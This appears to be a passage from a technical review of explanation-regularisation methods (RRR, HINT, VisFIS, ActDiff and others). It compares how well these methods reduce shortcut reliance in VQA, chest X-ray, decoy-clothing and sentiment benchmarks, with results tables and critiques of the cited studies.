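This result doesn't show that annotations are useless for such a penalty in general. The other three terms still had correct annotations in this experiment and may have supplied what the invariance term lacked. The features are also boxes from an object detector, not pixels, and there is no single marked shortcut comparable to a grey square.

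### Faulty cues and faulty tests

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier experiments underestimated these methods because much of the guidance was wrong. An object detector often misses the object a question is about or mislabels it. In their GQA experiments, only 30% of the training questions and about 27% of the test questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them.

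The usual way of choosing the relevant boxes makes this worse, because it selects them by how much they overlap with the annotated region and ignores their content. If a question is about a cow and the detector has labelled the box there as something else, training still rewards the network for using that box. Overlap alone marked an average of 5.4 boxes per question as relevant, and 2.6 remained when Reich and Schultz also checked the content.

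They replaced the detector's usual features with word vectors for each object's name, attributes and position, to check what each box contained. They corrected wrong objects and added missing ones for training, but left the detector's mistakes in the test pictures. The table gives accuracy on the shifted GQA test questions where the detector had found everything needed. "Attention alignment" trains the network's attention weights to match the human scores, a method that had made no difference in the HINT paper.

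| Method (UpDn) | Detector's features, cues by overlap | Corrected features, cues by overlap | Corrected features, cues by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| Attention alignment | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Self-critical reasoning | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |

Correcting the features without any grounding method gained 6.6 points, more than any of the methods added afterwards. With corrected features and exact cues, VisFIS gained another 6.3 points and attention alignment gained 3.6. HINT and self-critical reasoning gained less than 2. On the complete shifted test set, which includes the questions with missing information, VisFIS gained 3.3 points.

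Reich and Schultz ran no version with random cues, so their experiment can't directly show how much of each gain comes from the annotations. The last two columns come closest to a control, since they differ only in how accurate the cues are. Exact cues improved VisFIS by 2.4 points and attention alignment by 2.2, so accurate annotations seem to matter for those two methods. The difference was 0.7 points for HINT and 0.4 for self-critical reasoning. The published GQA results don't include the variation between runs, so differences that small could be due to chance. Most of the gain from HINT and self-critical reasoning could still come from the regularising effect that Shrestha and colleagues found.

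The results on LXMERT are less favourable than Reich and Schultz suggest when they describe them as broadly confirming the findings for UpDn. With corrected features and exact cues, VisFIS raised accuracy on the same kind of question from 69.9% to 72.7%, but HINT lowered it to 67.7% and self-critical reasoning left it almost unchanged at 70.0%.

Reich and Schultz also tried their procedure on VQA-HAT, where it gave no consistent benefit. VisFIS and plain UpDn, both trained with corrected features, reached 28.6% on the shifted questions with complete information, and individual runs differed from these averages by up to about two points. The annotations in VQA-HAT are heat maps that don't name an object, and the available image labels cover only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA. Reich and Schultz recommend GQA for such tests because its questions refer explicitly to annotated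 objects. GQA is therefore better for testing whether correct annotations can help, but not for testing whether they help with the vaguer questions people actually ask.

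## Whether a better explanation means less use of the shortcut

A penalty can lower the importance scores on a shortcut without reducing how much the network relies on it. One check is to recompute the scores with an explanation method that was not used in training. A stricter check is to test the network's predictions on images that contain only the shortcut.

### Wrong-reason scores under three explanation methods

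Friedrich and colleagues scored every trained network with input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME hides random groups of pixels, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model whose weights serve as importance scores. Their tables abbreviate input gradients as "IG", which in most other papers means integrated gradients. The table gives wrong-reason scores in per cent, and lower is better.

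| Training | Digits: input gradients | Digits: Grad-CAM | Digits: LIME | Lesions: input gradients | Lesions: Grad-CAM | Lesions: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
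| HINT | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

RRR and the Grad-CAM penalty do best on the explanation method used in training. On digits, RRR cut the input-gradient score from 23.1 to 0.0 but the LIME score only from 59.8 to 32.1. On the lesions, the Grad-CAM penalty cut the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9, while accuracy on unpatched lesions stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the training explanation method. They still count the lower scores on the lesions as a success, although the networks' answers don't confirm it.

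Some of the improvement carries over to other explanation methods. RRR also lowered the Grad-CAM score on digits, from 38.7 to 13.3. Training on counterexamples, which adds no explanation term to the loss, lowered all three scores on digits, so a network that really changes its behaviour can improve on every method at once.

The table is less fair to CDEP and RBR because it includes neither contextual decomposition nor influence functions, the explanations they penalize. Their scores show only how well the effect of each penalty transfers to other explanation methods. CDEP might have scored near zero on contextual decomposition.

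HINT is the clearest example that these scores and accuracy don't always improve together. On digits, its Grad-CAM score rose from 38.7 to 46.8 while its test accuracy rose from 78.9% to 96.6%. On clothing, its Grad-CAM score fell from 34.8 to 27.8 and its accuracy didn't change. HINT rewards attention to the digit but doesn't necessarily remove the square's influence, which may explain the result on digits but not the one on clothing.

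### Why the LIME scores stop near 30%

On digits, counterexamples and every other method except HINT ended with LIME scores between 32 and 38. All of these methods had restored accuracy, so the scores may not mean that the networks still use the square.

A rough calculation suggests that noise would produce about this score. Suppose LIME gave the pixels random values, normally distributed around zero. The wrong-reason score sets the negative values to zero, which leaves an average of 0.40 standard deviations. About 34% of the random values exceed that average, so the score would be about 34%. In practice the digit's high values raise the average, so the score for noise would be somewhat lower.

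The score of a network trained on digits without squares would settle the question, but Friedrich and colleagues don't report it. Without it, a LIME score of 32 is weak evidence that RRR left the shortcut in place.

### Penalising several explanations at once

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, reused the same small network and added several explanation terms to one loss, each with its own λ. XIL stands for explanatory interactive machine learning, their name for training with feedback on explanations. They also added integrated gradients to the list of scores. The table gives their results on digits, in per cent.

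| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 23.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 98.8 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| RRR + Grad-CAM penalty | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 98.1 |
| RRR + Grad-CAM penalty + RBR | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 98.3 |
| RRR + HINT | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 27.4 | 94.4 |

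The combinations lower several scores together, as intended, but they don't improve accuracy, and none brings the LIME score much below 27. RRR combined with HINT has the lowest LIME score in the table but is 4.4 points less accurate than RRR alone. On the clothing data, adding the Grad-CAM penalty to RRR reduced the Grad-CAM score from 24.2 to 2.7 but also lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 86.9%. Each extra term also adds computation and another λ to tune.

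A network could be flat at every training picture and steep in between. Integrated gradients should detect a steep stretch along its path, so RRR's integrated-gradients score of 0.0 on these squares suggests that this network did not satisfy the penalty in that way.

HINT's input-gradient score on digits is 11.9 in the 2022 study but 21.9 in the follow-up. The standard deviation and the other results are the same in both, so one of the two scores is probably a typo.

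### The same check on text classifiers

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) ran the transfer test on a language model that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. Their annotations mark the words that justify each label, and the added loss term pulls the model's importance scores towards those words. They measured plausibility as the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50% is chance.

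Training on the attention weights of the top layer raised the plausibility of those weights from 35.6% to 78.6%, but barely changed the plausibility of other explanations. It went from 50.7% to 50.6% for input gradients multiplied by the input, and from 57.5% to 57.8% for DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through all the layers. When measured layer by layer, plausibility improved only in the top layer.

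A transformer can easily attend only to the words an annotation marks and still use information from unmarked ones. A lower layer copies information from an unmarked word into the vector that represents a marked word, and the top layer then attends only to the marked word. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in image networks, where a shortcut with almost no input gradient could dominate the last layer.

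Ferreira and colleagues then forced the explanation loss close to its minimum and used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of every layer. The other explanations improved too, and DecompX rose to 81.3%. But the model's classification got worse, by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four collections of reviews from other sources. The version trained on top-layer attention had gained 0.2 to 2.1 points on the same collections, although only its top layer had changed. So the only models that relied much more on the marked words generalised worse.

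These experiments cover one pretrained model and one task, and the annotations mark evidence rather than a known shortcut. A model that has to ignore every unmarked word may lose useful context, which is not a risk when the model only has to ignore a grey square.

### Chest X-rays and the missing link to accuracy

Viviano and colleagues looked for a link between better heat maps and better accuracy on shifted data. They trained a ResNet-18 on three tasks:

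- **Crosses.** The network decides whether a picture contains one cross or two. A box sits at the bottom right of every training picture with two crosses and at the bottom left of every one with a single cross. The test pictures reverse this.
- **Hospital.** The network looks for an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients come from one X-ray collection (PadChest) and 10% from another (NIH). The test reverses the shares. The mask is a circle that excludes the edges of the picture.
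- **View.** The network looks for pneumonia. Some X-rays pass through the chest from front to back and others from back to front, and 90% of the sick patients in training have the same view. The test again reverses this. Radiologists' boxes mark the diseased areas.

Both X-ray tasks also have a control version in which illness is unrelated to hospital or view.

Two of the training methods penalise input gradients outside the mask. One is RRR, and the other is GradMask, which uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. A third method, ActDiff, uses no explanation. It makes a copy *x′* of the picture with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and asks the network to describe both in the same way:

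$$
\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{clf}}+\lambda\,\lVert o(x')-o(x)\rVert_2
$$

Here *o* is the list of numbers the network computes just before its answer. An adversarial method has the same aim but uses a second network, which is trained to tell the two descriptions apart while the first is trained to prevent this. The last method is a control that trains on the shuffled copies and tests on whole pictures.

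The table shows AUC on the shifted test and the overlap (shared area divided by combined area) between the mask and the most important pixels according to integrated gradients. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
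| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the control versions, the unpenalised network reached an AUC of 0.93 on hearts and 0.76 on pneumonia, so the shortcuts seriously hurt performance. On the view task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20, which is far worse than guessing, to 0.68, yet its heat maps overlapped with the diseased areas even less than before. On the hospital task, the network trained on shuffled copies had the best average AUC, while ActDiff had by far the best overlap. In the control version of the hospital task, GradMask improved the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48 but the AUC by only 0.01.

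On the crosses, by contrast, overlap and accuracy rose together, probably because the box is in a known place outside the mask. Hospitals and views leave traces throughout an X-ray, in the contrast and the shape of the chest, so a network can keep all its importance inside the lungs and still recognise the hospital. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a specific location.

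On the crosses, the network trained on shuffled copies could not learn the box and did well on the reversed test, yet its heat maps still highlighted the box. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask also respond to similar features outside it. A heat map that highlights a shortcut therefore does not prove that the network depends on it.

The study is a poor test of RRR in particular. The search for λ covered 0.0001 to 10, and the value selected for RRR on both shifted X-ray tasks was 0.0001, the smallest allowed. At that value the penalty probably had almost no effect, which would explain why RRR matched the unpenalised network on the view task. Viviano and colleagues also caution that their samples were small and their shifts large.

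They chose λ using validation pictures with the reversed bias. When they gave the validation pictures the same bias as the training pictures and fixed λ at 1, the validation scores no longer revealed poor test performance. On the hospital task, the RRR network scored 0.96 in validation and 0.59 on the test. They recommend taking validation pictures from a different source, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

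### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

The most thorough test of whether explanations and behaviour change together dates from 2026. Dembinsky and colleagues pasted clothing from FashionMNIST, at random sizes, angles and positions, onto small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The network has to name the garment. They then added one of three shortcuts:

- **Patch.** A coloured square in the upper left corner.
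- **Background.** The kind of object in the photograph behind the garment.
- **Colour.** A tint over the whole picture.

In three versions of the dataset, the shortcut matches the garment in 50%, 80% and 95% of the training pictures, respectively. A fourth version has no shortcut. Each version has 20,000 training pictures and two test sets of 5,000, one where the shortcut matches the garment as often as in training and one with shortcuts assigned at random. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on everyday photographs.

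They took the four terms of *VisFIS* and tested them one at a time. Sufficiency adds training pictures that show only the garment, and uncertainty adds pictures that hide it. The other two constrain the explanation. Let ξ be the map of input gradients, made positive and scaled to add up to 1, and *G* a mask with a 1 on every pixel of the garment:

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{invariance}}=\lVert \xi\odot(1-G)\rVert_1,\qquad
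\mathcal L_{\text{alignment}}=1-\cos(\xi,G)
$$

Invariance works like RRR, while alignment rewards importance on the garment, as HINT does.

Invariance and alignment raised Importance Mass, the share of importance on the garment, by up to 14 points on average, but raised average accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. Uncertainty rarely helped. Combining all four terms didn't add their benefits together, though Dembinsky and colleagues reused the separately chosen weights instead of tuning them together.

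Sufficiency did best against patches and strong background shortcuts, because keeping only the garment removes both. This can't remove a tint, which also colours the garment. Against tints, invariance and alignment came closer to sufficiency, but their gains were also small. In the version without a shortcut, no term noticeably improved accuracy.

The plausibility gains also depended on the explanation method. Dembinsky and colleagues computed heat maps with six methods. The three that rely on gradients (plain input gradients, an average over noisy copies, and integrated gradients) improved in similar ways. The other three (hiding patches of the picture, LIME, and the related method SHAP) improved less, and less consistently. The same pattern appeared in the wrong-reason scores, which came from a smaller network and easier pictures.

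### Pictures with only the garment or only the shortcut

To find out what the networks used, Dembinsky and colleagues made two more sets of test pictures. One keeps the garment and replaces everything else with the average background colour. The other keeps only the shortcut, which now always matches the correct label. A network that ignores the shortcut should do well on the first set and no better than guessing (10%) on the second.

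A network that recognises 60% of the garments but answers correctly on 90% of the patches has a foreground preference of −30 points. This difference has to be read alongside the two accuracies, because a penalty term that lowers both can also raise the difference.

The unpenalised ResNet-18 relied mainly on the patch at all three match strengths. With backgrounds and tints, it relied mostly on the garment when the match was weak and increasingly on the shortcut as the match strengthened. The sufficiency penalty most reliably shifted the network towards the garment, again for patches and strong backgrounds. The invariance and alignment penalties produced smaller shifts in some settings. The uncertainty penalty often lowered both accuracies.

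This test needs no explanation method, so changing a network's heat maps alone cannot improve its result. The test does need shortcuts that can be shown on their own, such as the grey squares and the coloured patches beside skin lesions. A hospital's imaging style would be hard to isolate in this way.

### When the heat map changes more than the network

To test whether the heat maps were faithful, Dembinsky and colleagues replaced pixels with an average value, once from the most important downwards (*M*) and once from the least important upwards (*L*). After each of *n* steps they recorded a 1 if the prediction was still the same and a 0 if not:

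$$
\mathrm{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3
$$

The last factor gives early steps more weight. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. If the prediction changes at the first step when the most important pixels go first, and only at the fourth when the least important go first, the score is 1.55.

Neither kind of improvement reliably raised this score. With background shortcuts at 95%, sufficiency improved accuracy and foreground preference for the ResNet-18, but the score fell for all six explanation methods. With patches at 95%, the combined terms improved accuracy, foreground preference and plausibility, but the score fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the heat maps towards the garment more than it shifted the network itself. The unpenalised network's maps could score well because they correctly highlighted the patch.

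Training a network to match annotations has been compared to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise it. Agreement with an annotation is useful evidence about a network that wasn't trained to agree, but after such training it mostly shows that the training succeeded in changing the heat map. *VisFIS* similarly found that plausible explanations were associated with correct answers only when the explanations were also faithful.

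### Why RRR did better on decoy clothing

The gain of at most 1.6 points is much smaller than the 31 points that RRR gained on clothing with grey squares, and differences between the experiments help to explain the gap. The smaller figure is an average, and some of the shortcuts were too weak to do much harm. The masks also differ, since RRR's covered only the square, while invariance penalises everything outside the garment.

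Scaling the map to sum to 1 probably matters too. Suppose 40% of the importance lies on the garment, 5% on the patch and 55% on the rest of the background. The invariance penalty is 0.60. If the network stops using the patch, the garment's share rises to 42% and the penalty falls only to 0.58. Training can get the same reduction by shifting importance from the rest of the background to the garment without changing the patch's share. A mask on the patch would apply the whole penalty to the shortcut.

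The penalty may also have been too weak, since the largest λ was 1 and the invariance term was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss. However, Dembinsky and colleagues report that small values of λ already changed the explanations and that the effect then levelled off.

Their results therefore count most directly against the common practice of marking the relevant object and training the gradients to match it. They guided training with input gradients only, so CDEP, the Grad-CAM penalty and TAP remain untested on this benchmark. All three shortcuts are synthetic, and the researchers propose testing natural ones next, especially in medical images.

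### Where such penalties remain useful

Dembinsky and colleagues argue that even penalties that constrain only the explanation can help when the annotations reflect the real cause of the label. As an example, they cite *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, in which Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a crack in a material. The target for the heat map came from the physics of the stress around the tip, so it specified how important each position should be, whereas a hand-drawn outline specifies only where the object is.

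Results on cracks still depended on the data set and the training set-up. All five training set-ups had an average reliability of at least 0.97 on two of the three data sets, but on the third their averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.94.
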